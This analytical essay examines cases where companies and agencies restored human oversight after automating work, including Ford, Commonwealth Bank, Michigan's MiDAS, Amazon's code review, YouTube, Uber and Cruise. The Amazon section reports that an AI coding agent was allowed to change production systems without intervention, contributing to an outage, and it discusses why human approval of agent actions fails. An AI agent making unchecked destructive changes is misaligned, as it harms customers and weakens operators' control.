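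Rogelberg and TTNews both reported that Ford expected about $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. This seems to be a misunderstanding. In *4 Things to Know About Ford's Second-Quarter Results*, House (2026), Ford's chief financial officer, gave $1 billion as the amount the company wanted to cut from those costs. In October, Whiston (2026) judged in *Ford Earnings*, an analyst's note for Morningstar, that Ford was doing a good job on the warranty and material costs it could control.

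Recalls have not yet confirmed the improvement. Ford issued 153 in 2025, more than any carmaker ever had in one year, covering nearly 13 million vehicles. Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026) counted another 34 by the time it was published. Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator", which is fair, since many involve cars that Ford designed before the veterans arrived. More recalls could also mean that Ford is looking harder for old faults. The Miami Herald reports that in November 2024, Ford agreed with the US road safety regulator to review three years of past recalls and expand any that had missed affected vehicles.

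JD Power's study covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so it can't show whether the new cars will last. The Autopian expects it will take a couple of years to find out, and an expert quoted by the Miami Herald thinks it will take more than five years for the newest models.

### Commonwealth Bank's cancelled job cuts

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That is about 44 calls a week for each job, or one every 51 minutes in a 38-hour week. Agents normally handle calls much faster than that, so the bank was presumably counting on larger savings later or on other changes.

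Staff had a very different impression of the workload. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* relays members' account that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union, which says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

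The bank withdrew the cuts in August, a few days before the next hearing. It told Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, which would have been hard for the bank to argue while it was paying overtime to get the phones answered. The bank acted without an order from the commission, but the prospect of defending the cuts there probably helped to change its mind.

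The voice bot may have worked just as the bank claimed. If weekly calls rose from a hypothetical 50,000 to 55,000 and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have to answer 3,000 more than before. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. If so, managers knew about the extra calls but misjudged how long they would continue. The case is therefore better evidence of a poor staffing forecast than of a faulty AI system.

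Commonwealth Bank restored the jobs quickly, partly because it had barely started to remove people. The 45 affected employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take the redundancy payment. Those who stayed already knew the customers and systems, so the bank did not have to recruit or train replacements. The decision would have been harder if the dispute had lasted a year and the staff had found other work.

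The cut was also small, since the 45 jobs were about 2 percent of the bank's contact centre staff, which Information Age reports was about 2,400. If all 45 workers stayed, the recovery share would be 1, but neither the bank's statement nor the union's announcement gives how many did.

The bank then apologised to the staff and said it was reviewing its internal processes. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* adds that it was offering them support. In its statement, the bank did not promise to withdraw the voice bot or avoid similar cuts in future. The union seems to have expected more disputes, since it called the outcome "no victory lap" and kept collecting members' accounts of jobs lost to AI and offshoring.

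The bank reversed a staffing decision, which did not obviously increase human oversight. The 45 workers answered customers' calls, and neither the bank's account nor the union's suggests that they monitored what the voice bot told people.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency is an older example from the public sector. Its fraud-detection software, MiDAS, followed fixed rules and did not learn from data as modern AI does. When it found a discrepancy between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the software recorded a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

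The rules could make honest claimants look fraudulent, because the software sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaged over all 13 weeks, her earnings come to $500 a week, so she seems to have been working while she claimed. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

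The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made on its own and concluded that 20,965 (93 percent) were wrong. In 2017 it finished a larger review of 40,195 fully automated cases and found that 85 percent were wrong.

The 2017 review also looked at 22,589 fraud findings in which staff had played some part, and 44 percent of those were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between 85 and 44 percent doesn't reliably measure what they contributed. Still, a process that gets nearly half of its fraud accusations wrong is hardly a working safeguard, even with a person involved. Together, the two groups imply about 44,000 false accusations, roughly in line with the usual estimate of 40,000.

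Claimants in Michigan could see the mistake as soon as they learned of the accusation, but they had little power over the agency. Unlike Ford's customers, who can buy from another carmaker, they couldn't claim unemployment benefits from a different agency. The state also collected the penalties, so false accusations brought in money, at least until people appealed.

Michigan's agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, about 22 months after it started in October 2013. Claimants and their supporters had sued in federal court that April, and the US Department of Labor had also raised concerns. The agency may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that this outside pressure contributed to its decision.

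People therefore resumed making the decisions long before the nine years that Dedyaev counts were over. Making the change secure took longer, since an agency that stops a practice by choice can start it again. Michigan law now forbids the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee has to examine the facts and decide independently.

Michigan is the clearest review reversal of the three cases, because a person must now approve a decision that software used to make alone. If the agency follows the law, the recovery share for fraud decisions is 1. But the 44 percent error rate is a reason not to read too much into that figure. An employee who has two minutes per case and usually agrees with the computer could comply while catching few mistakes.

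### What made the difference

| | Ford | Commonwealth Bank | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the harm | Car owners, and Ford through repair costs | Staff facing redundancy and colleagues with extra calls | Claimants accused of fraud |
| Who noticed | Customers and Ford's managers | Staff | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Who forced the change | Ford's managers | The union, using a workplace tribunal | Claimants in court, with federal pressure |
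| Time to return | About four years from the 2019 cuts to the first hires | Weeks | About 22 months |
| What returned | Expert design reviews and people to retrain the AI | Up to 45 customer service jobs | Human decisions on fraud |

How quickly the organizations restored people had little to do with how serious the harm was. Commonwealth Bank had the smallest problem and fixed it fastest. Its staff knew about the extra calls immediately, they had a union that could take the matter to a tribunal, and the bank still employed the people it needed. Michigan's claimants suffered far more and waited nearly two years.

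Ford's long delay may have come from slow learning about what was wrong rather than from hysteresis. It would be hysteresis if Ford's managers had understood early on that they needed the experts but held off because rebuilding the group was too expensive. Poon's account fits slow learning better, because he describes a mistaken belief about what AI could do and a late recognition that something had to change. Slow learning can also add to hysteresis, because more experts retire while managers look for the cause, which makes rebuilding the group more expensive.

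How much pressure Ford was under to bring people back depends on the size of its losses as well as on who made the decision. No court or regulator seems to have made it hire the engineers, but the defects had already cost it at least $1 billion on a single model.

All three organisations could also discover their mistakes without the people they had lost. Ford had warranty claims, Commonwealth Bank had incoming calls, and Michigan had claimants who knew they had done nothing wrong. Many automated errors produce no such evidence. If MiDAS had underpaid people by a few dollars a week instead of accusing them of fraud, most would probably never have checked, and nobody would have gone to court.

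## Amazon's extra review of AI-assisted code

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by less experienced engineers. This would be a review reversal, since AI would still do the work but people would check more of it. Amazon denies introducing this rule but has confirmed a narrower one, which followed a small outage in December 2025. Leaked documents describe a third set of checks, which Amazon planned to keep for only 90 days.

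### Code review and sign-off

An engineer at a large software company usually edits a copy of the code rather than the version customers are using. In code review, a colleague reads the change, looks for mistakes and asks for corrections. When the colleague approves the change, software typically runs some tests and copies it to the live system, which engineers call production. A company can require this approval, or sign-off, from any colleague, two colleagues, or someone senior.

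A reviewer can approve a change after half an hour of study or after ten seconds, and the approval looks the same in the records.

"AI-assisted" can mean that AI wrote the code, acted on the live system, or only gave advice that an engineer followed. This ambiguity explains part of the disagreement between Amazon and the press.

### The rule Amazon confirms

In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working in one region. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to The Stack, a technology news site, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been two such outages and that engineers had let the AI agent fix a problem "without intervention".

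Amazon blamed user error in a statement that TechTarget dates to February 20, 2026. It said that someone had misconfigured an access role, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the report of a second AWS outage was false. A misconfigured role doesn't rule out an AI agent's involvement in the December outage. The role's permissions determined how much damage anyone using it could do, and an AI agent may have been using it.

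Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This is the best-established return of human review in the case, because Amazon announced it itself. But the rule may be quite limited. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for AI agents. Reviewing access is also different from reviewing changes, since an agent could make 50 changes that no one reads after a colleague approves its access.

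Amazon says that no customer asked about the outage and that it added the safeguards because it tries to learn from every incident. If so, Amazon added this extra review under very little pressure. But it made these claims in response to a critical news story, and it did not say when it had introduced the safeguards.

### The March outages and the disputed rule

Amazon's shopping site had more serious trouble in the first week of March. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon lost 120,000 orders on March 2, when customers saw wrong delivery times, and another 6.3 million on March 5. Shoppers could not check out or see prices during the March 5 outage, which lasted six hours according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

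Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shops, used part of a regular weekly meeting on March 10 to discuss the problems. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's reporting, which drew on internal emails and a briefing note. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many customers or systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Whoever deleted it may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing admission.

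Amazon published a correction that disputes much of this coverage.

| | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| How often AI was involved | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a pattern that began in the third quarter of 2025 | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
| What the AI did | Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the outage on March 2 | An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki; no incident involved AI-written code |
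| Who must approve changes | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no such requirement |

The two accounts of the incidents conflict less than they seem to. Amazon counted incidents from a single week, while the briefing note covered several months. In one incident, an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice, which makes the change AI-assisted even if the AI wrote no code. It is harder to see why Amazon's statement calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", since the engineer's mistake came from the tool's advice. The company seems to mean that the engineer was responsible for checking the advice, and that its systems should have kept one person's mistake from spreading so far.

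The accounts do conflict about senior approval, possibly because Amazon planned the rule and then dropped or narrowed it. Treadwell's email reportedly went out before the meeting and described what the meeting would introduce. Amazon also has a commercial reason to play down the risks, since it sells AI coding tools. But Amazon says the Financial Times had to correct some of its first claims, and nobody has published the rule itself.

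Later coverage makes the rule look better established than it is. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* present it as fact, but both rely on the Financial Times. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* also says Amazon introduced the extra reviews, but gives no source.

Even if the rule existed, it may have added review that Amazon never had before. The Decoder notes that Amazon's engineers have always reviewed each other's code, and that only the special approval for AI-assisted changes was new. The rule would count as a reversal if ordinary review had weakened as engineers came to rely on AI. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that this was happening and that people "stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, and there are no public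 figures on how much review Amazon's engineers did before or after they adopted AI tools, so nobody outside the company can calculate a recovery share.

### The 90-day reset

Business Insider was the original source for what Amazon reportedly called a "code safety reset". It obtained an internal document in which Treadwell announced "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. Roytburg reports that CNBC also obtained internal documents in which Treadwell promised controlled friction, so the evidence for that promise doesn't come from Business Insider alone.

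The reset covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV lists three requirements for engineers working on them:

- Two people had to review their work before they made a change.
- They had to record the change and get approval in an internal tool.
- They had to use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules.

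These requirements reportedly applied to changes made with or without AI help. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny creating new approval rules for "engineers working with AI tools" while asking everyone who worked on these systems to get more approvals. In its reply in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon disputes the senior sign-off rule but not the reset.

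The outages also suggest that AI was only part of the problem. According to the internal documents, the March 5 outage came from a change that someone put into production without formal documentation and approval. None of the reports links that change to AI, and Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders in that outage as in the one linked to Q. The reset would have been sensible even if no engineer at Amazon had used AI. AI may have contributed indirectly, since NDTV reports that engineers were producing more code with it and that this was causing problems in review.

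If the 90 days began with the March 10 meeting, they ended around June 8. There seems to be no public information about what happened next. Amazon may have dropped the second reviewer, kept the rule, or automated the checks.

According to Treadwell's document, Amazon would invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard is software that applies a fixed rule, such as blocking any change without a completed approval form. An agentic safeguard uses an AI agent to examine the change. If Amazon carried out this plan, it may now check its code more thoroughly than before the outages while people do less of the checking. In that case, the two human reviewers would have been a stopgap until better automation was ready.

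### Who is responsible for checking

In June, about when the 90 days were due to end, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on people to approve everything an AI agent does. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares approving an agent's actions to answering hospital alarms. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones becomes less careful and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to go from doing it well to doing it poorly "pretty quickly".

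Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and Amazon logs which person it was acting for. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible. Amazon also sets limits in advance by prohibiting destructive actions and capping each agent's permissions.

Accountability gives engineers a reason to check their agents' work, but it doesn't replace a second reader. Code review helps partly because the reviewer doesn't share the author's assumptions. An engineer who misunderstands the payment system may give an agent the wrong instructions, then miss the error even when reading the code carefully. The logs will show which engineer was responsible, but only after customers have lost their orders.

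Amazon's October guidance for software engineers also emphasises individual responsibility. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, says Amazon wants to judge engineers by their long-term effect on customers, the business and their teams. Terkowitz is an executive in the retail division, where the March outages happened. He or she is enthusiastic about AI and expects it to be "at the center of software engineering practice", but leaves engineers to judge when to use it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, quotes the memo's advice that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing".

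Managers also have to use their judgment. According to a Chinese summary of the memo, Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), Amazon expects them to have done production work with AI tools themselves and to be able to describe a task where AI helped and one where it didn't. Osmonbekov adds that managers should find out why the people who use AI least use it so little, and whether those who use it most produce correspondingly more.

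Neither Osmonbekov nor Sina mentions a requirement for senior approval or a second reviewer. This is weak evidence that Amazon dropped the checks, because companies normally put such rules in deployment procedures, not in descriptions of an engineer's role. The guidance does show what Amazon rewards. Terkowitz admits that long-term outcomes can take a while to appear and be hard to trace to a cause, and that Amazon has sometimes measured AI use or counted code changes and reviews instead. An engineer whose manager counts reviews looks better after approving ten changes quickly than after studying two. Terkowitz warns against treating such numbers as targets. In May, Amazon closed an unofficial internal ranking of AI use after employees had reportedly run agents on pointless tasks to climb it.

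Amazon also still values speed. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

### A restored rule with less scrutiny

Even if Amazon did introduce the senior approval rule and engineers followed it, each change could still get much less attention than before AI, because there are more changes to read.

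The time a reviewer has for each change is

t = (S × M) / (N × k),

where S is the number of senior engineers, M the minutes each can spend on review per week, N the number of changes per week, and k the number of reviewers per change.

Suppose a team of ten senior engineers can each spend eight hours (480 minutes) a week on review. If the team receives 200 changes a week and one engineer reads each change, there are 10 × 480 / 200 = 24 minutes per change. If AI doubles the number of changes to 400 and the number of senior engineers stays the same, that falls to 12 minutes. Requiring two of them to read every change, which sounds stricter, would leave each reader only six minutes per change.

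Job cuts can make this worse. If two of the ten leave and one person reads each change, the time available for each change falls from 12 minutes to 9.6. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg says the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, though, and it isn't clear how many senior engineers left. One longtime employee, quoted by PC Gamer, described the workload as "untenable".

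Suppose the team had stopped all review while AI doubled the number of changes, and then brought the rule back. The recovery share is 1 if we measure by the rule, because every change again needs a senior engineer's approval. It is (12 − 0) / (24 − 0), or 0.5, if we measure by minutes of review per change.

The effect on customers could be larger than that. Suppose one change in 20 contains a serious fault, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of these faults with 24 minutes per change but only 40 percent with 12. Four of the ten faults in the original 200 changes would get through, compared with 12 of the 20 in the 400 changes. Customers would see three times as many serious faults, even though a senior engineer had approved every change. The rule would still be worth having, because without it all 20 would get through.

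Some faults in AI-written code are easy to miss in a quick review. David Loker, a vice president at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but relied on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. He said it might have passed a quick review and would have brought down their database. In a December 2025 study of 470 changes to open-source software, CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written changes as in human-written ones. AI models have improved since then, so that ratio may now be too high.

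The calculation leaves out some ways AI could help reviewers. Automated tests might catch the simpler mistakes before a person sees the change, leaving reviewers more of the 12 minutes for the harder ones. AI could also save senior engineers time on their own coding. If each of the ten saved four hours a week and spent them on review, the team would have 18 minutes per change instead of 12. But Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the software company Fastly in which nearly 30 percent of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved.

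A company can also keep reviews thorough by applying a strict rule to fewer changes, as Amazon reportedly did when it limited the reset to 335 systems. If 100 of the team's 400 weekly changes affect critical systems, and two senior engineers read each of those, the senior engineers have 10 × 480 / (100 × 2) = 24 minutes per reading. That is as long as before AI, and each critical change gets a second reader. But this would use all of the senior engineers' review time, so they would read none of the other 300 changes.

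## Whether restored supervision lasted at YouTube, Uber and Cruise

Amazon planned its extra code checks for only 90 days, and outsiders don't know what happened afterwards. Three older cases have a longer record. YouTube sent human reviewers home in 2020 and gradually brought them back. Uber put a second person back in its self-driving test cars in 2018, and the robotaxi company Cruise put drivers back in its cars in 2024. Uber and Cruise both left the business soon afterwards, and their former rival Waymo now runs a large taxi service with nobody behind the wheel.

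The technology has improved a lot since these cases, but they can still show whether human supervision lasted after a company restored it.

### YouTube's reviewers in the pandemic

YouTube uses software to find videos that may break its rules, but it needs people to judge them because the software flags many harmless ones. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

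On March 16, 2020, YouTube announced that it would reduce staffing at some sites and let software remove some videos without human review. It let the software remove more videos, accepting that some removals would be wrong, because limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could check would have left more harmful videos online. It tolerated more mistakes in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

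To limit the damage, YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals.

In the table below, the 2020 removals come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstated videos from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020). The 2019 figures come from an earlier Tubefilter article. The last row comes from Google's *Transparency Report*, which showed these figures in March 2025 without naming the quarter.

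| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Successful appeals | Reinstated per 1,000 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | 4 |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | about 50% | 14 |
| Later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 8 |

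YouTube said that removals more than doubled in the second quarter of 2020, but these counts show that they rose 87 percent. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software had found 95 percent of the removed videos. Software finds most of the removed videos in normal times too, so this figure doesn't mean that 95 percent were removed without a human check.

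The appeals are better evidence of what happened without the reviewers. Creators appealed nearly the same share of removals in both quarters, 2.7 and then 2.9 percent, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the later one. YouTube therefore reinstated about 14 of every 1,000 videos it removed, up from 7. Mistakes may have increased more than this, since creators who receive no strike have less reason to appeal.

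In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers because the software was less precise. The newspaper's story, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), reported that the pandemic had put "some" of a team of 10,000 offline. No public count exists of how many stopped work or how many returned, so outsiders can't calculate what share came back.

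YouTube had still not fully restored human supervision seven months later. On April 23, 2021, it announced that it would "continue to rely more on technology" because infections were rising in parts of the world (YouTube, 2021). The pandemic had caused the original cut and was not over, so this delay is not evidence that declines in oversight are sticky.

Google (2022) reported that removals had fallen to about 5.6 million in the third quarter of 2022, half the peak. By the last row of the table they had risen again to 9.5 million, but only 15 percent of appeals succeeded. The lower success rate may partly reflect weaker appeals, because creators were now appealing 5 percent of removals. But weaker appeals can't explain why the number of reinstated videos per 1,000 removals also fell, almost to its early 2020 level. Either people were again checking more videos before removal or the software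 had become more accurate, and we can't tell which from these figures.

YouTube had nearly every advantage in restoring human review. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* described the extra automation as temporary from the start, and Google promised to pay contractors on reduced schedules for the hours they would have worked. Google had cut human review to protect people's health, so no manager had to give up a planned saving to restore it. The reviewers were still available and already knew the rules. Rebuilding the team should therefore have cost very little, so there was little reason to expect hysteresis.

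YouTube's case shows that a gap in human review can be temporary. It is weak evidence about companies that dismiss their reviewers to keep up with competitors, because YouTube didn't dismiss its reviewers and wasn't responding to competition.

### Large platforms in 2025 and 2026

Large platforms have since given AI more of this work for ordinary business reasons. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 741,820 notices from people and organisations in the EU reporting content they believed was illegal. It processed 221,631 of them, or 30 percent, with no human involvement, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). For Google Maps, the share was 66 percent. YouTube's 30 percent can't be compared with the removals of 2020, because it covers outside complaints rather than videos that YouTube's own software found.

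Meta announced a larger change on March 19, 2026. Over the next few years, it will use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. People will still review some content, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) presents the new systems as already performing consistently better than Meta's current methods. But in the full sentence, quoted by Social Media Today, Meta says it will deploy them "once we've seen them consistently perform better".

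If Meta keeps to that condition, it will cut human review only where the review has become less useful. But Meta will judge this itself, and a mistake could be harder to undo than YouTube's temporary change. YouTube kept paying its reviewers while they were at home. When Meta ends a contract, the contractor may dismiss the moderators or move them to other clients, and Meta would have to find and train new ones to restore human review.

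Users still find many moderation mistakes after the fact. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, cites European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions with platforms in the first two years of the act, the EU's law for online platforms. The platforms reversed about 30 percent of those decisions, or nearly 50 million. The 30 percent isn't an error rate for AI, because people made some of the original decisions and users mostly contest the ones they think are wrong.

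At YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles each appeal. Human review can continue at this stage even if people no longer review videos before YouTube removes them. But like Klarna's option to ask for a person, an appeal helps only people who complain. Appeals won't correct a decision to leave up a scam, because the uploader has no reason to challenge it.

### Uber's second operator

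Uber's self-driving unit tested cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. Each car originally carried two people to oversee the software that drove it. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events.

In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two operator roles, leaving one operator per car. It had installed a tablet that made recording events easier, and it told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

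About five months later, on March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, which also gave the operator time to take over. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

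A second operator might have seen the woman or reminded the first one to watch the road. The NTSB named the first operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor, so it did not blame the crash on the lack of a second operator alone. Uber filmed them but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. It had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

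Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on December 20, 2018, each car again had two people in it. The recovery share for operators per car was therefore 1, about 14 months after Uber removed the second operator.

Uber's new supervision was probably better than the original. The second person now had to watch the road as well as record events. A camera system sounded an alert if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift.

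But the company was supervising much less driving. In Tempe, its cars had followed an 11.2-mile route at up to 45 miles per hour. In Pittsburgh, they drove around a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, and they were still limited to that loop when the NTSB completed its report in late 2019.

Uber removed the second operator for a modest convenience and restored one after a death and a state suspension. Restoring the operator took more pressure than removing one, which looks like hysteresis, but as at Ford, it could also reflect learning.

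Uber never resumed large-scale testing, so its case doesn't show whether the restored supervision would have lasted at that scale. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. In 2025 Uber began offering Waymo's driverless cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta.

### Cruise's return with human drivers

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, had gone further than Uber by removing the safety drivers from its cars. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) reports that Cruise at its height ran robotaxis in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The collision led California to suspend the company's permits, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. Cruise then stopped its driverless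 service everywhere.

Cruise's cars returned to the road in 2024 with people behind the wheel. The driverless service had not come back, although Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* says that Cruise resumed "robotaxi operations" in February 2024. Mathews (2024) reported that GM executives spent more than a year after the pause promising that the robotaxis would be back soon.

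Cruise could not keep the drivers permanently and still have the business it wanted. A robotaxi with a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, because the company pays for the sensors and software as well as the driver. Cruise was therefore likely to remove the drivers either when it trusted its software again or when it ran out of money.

On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited the time and resources needed to expand the service and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". A week earlier, Waymo had announced that it would expand to Miami. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by ending the funding.

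Restoring the drivers probably wasn't the main reason for Cruise's failure. The company had also lost its California permits and more than a year of driverless service, and it reportedly paid the injured pedestrian $8 million to $12 million. Cruise's technology may have been weaker than Waymo's from the start, which would help explain both the collision and the later exit.

GM moved its effort to Super Cruise, a system for private cars that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. At the end of 2024, GM offered it on more than 20 models, and customers drove over 10 million miles a month with it. People still supervise the software in these cars, but they are customers rather than trained staff. GM hopes to eventually make personal vehicles fully autonomous.

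### One company and the whole industry

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has meanwhile grown quickly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that its driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Earlier in the year, Waymo said the cars were driving over 4 million miles a week.

Waymo begins in each new city or vehicle with some human supervision in the car, which it plans to remove. In July 2026, it was still testing its new Hyundai cars with a specialist present. It was also preparing to remove the specialists from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, where employees would ride before the public.

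A company can restore supervision while its industry as a whole continues to lose it. The share of an industry's driving that people supervise from inside the car is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where w is each company's share of all the miles driven and s is the share of its own miles that it supervises. S can fall because a company removes its supervisors, which lowers s, or because companies with supervisors lose business to companies without them, which changes w.

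Suppose two robotaxi companies each drive half of the miles and neither uses safety drivers any longer, so S is 0. After a crash, the first company puts a driver back in every car but cuts its service until it drives only 5 percent of the miles. Its own recovery share is 1, but S rises to just 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0, or 0.05. If the company then closes, S returns to 0, even though no company decided to remove the restored drivers and keep its cars running.

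Uber and Cruise roughly followed this path. Anyone who studied only their decisions to bring people back would count two successful reversals and miss that most robotaxi growth came from a company whose cars had no drivers.

Uber and Cruise are too few cases to show that restoring supervision usually causes a business to lose its market position. Both had just had serious crashes, which would have hurt them whatever they did about supervision. YouTube brought reviewers back and remained one of the largest video platforms.

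The decline in supervision is clear only for robotaxis. Counting driver assistance in private cars as part of the industry would make the decline look much smaller, or might even turn it into an increase. GM's customers were supervising 10 million miles a month in late 2024, which is not negligible next to Waymo's 4 million a week, or about 17 million a month.

### Safety without a driver

Having fewer human supervisors does not necessarily make a system more dangerous. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. By its count, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 1,026 for human drivers and about 185 for its cars, or one every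 1.5 million miles.

These are Waymo's own calculations, but Quartz (2026) notes that the company reports its crashes to federal authorities and that its research, some of it with the insurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review. The article also cites analysts' warnings that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are rare. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths in 270 million miles. The evidence is therefore much stronger for injuries than for deaths.

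Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, but the question about oversight is whether the cars would be safer with someone watching them. A car much safer than human drivers could still benefit from a supervisor who caught some of its remaining mistakes.

Supervisors in robotaxis might now prevent very little. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they miss more failures when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. A supervisor who spent 2,000 hours a year in a Waymo car averaging 15 miles per hour would travel 30,000 miles a year and experience an injury crash about once every 49 years. Some of those crashes would be another driver's fault and impossible to prevent, and few people could stay alert for decades while waiting for the rest. If supervisors would prevent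 so little, their disappearance from robotaxis is not a sticky decline.

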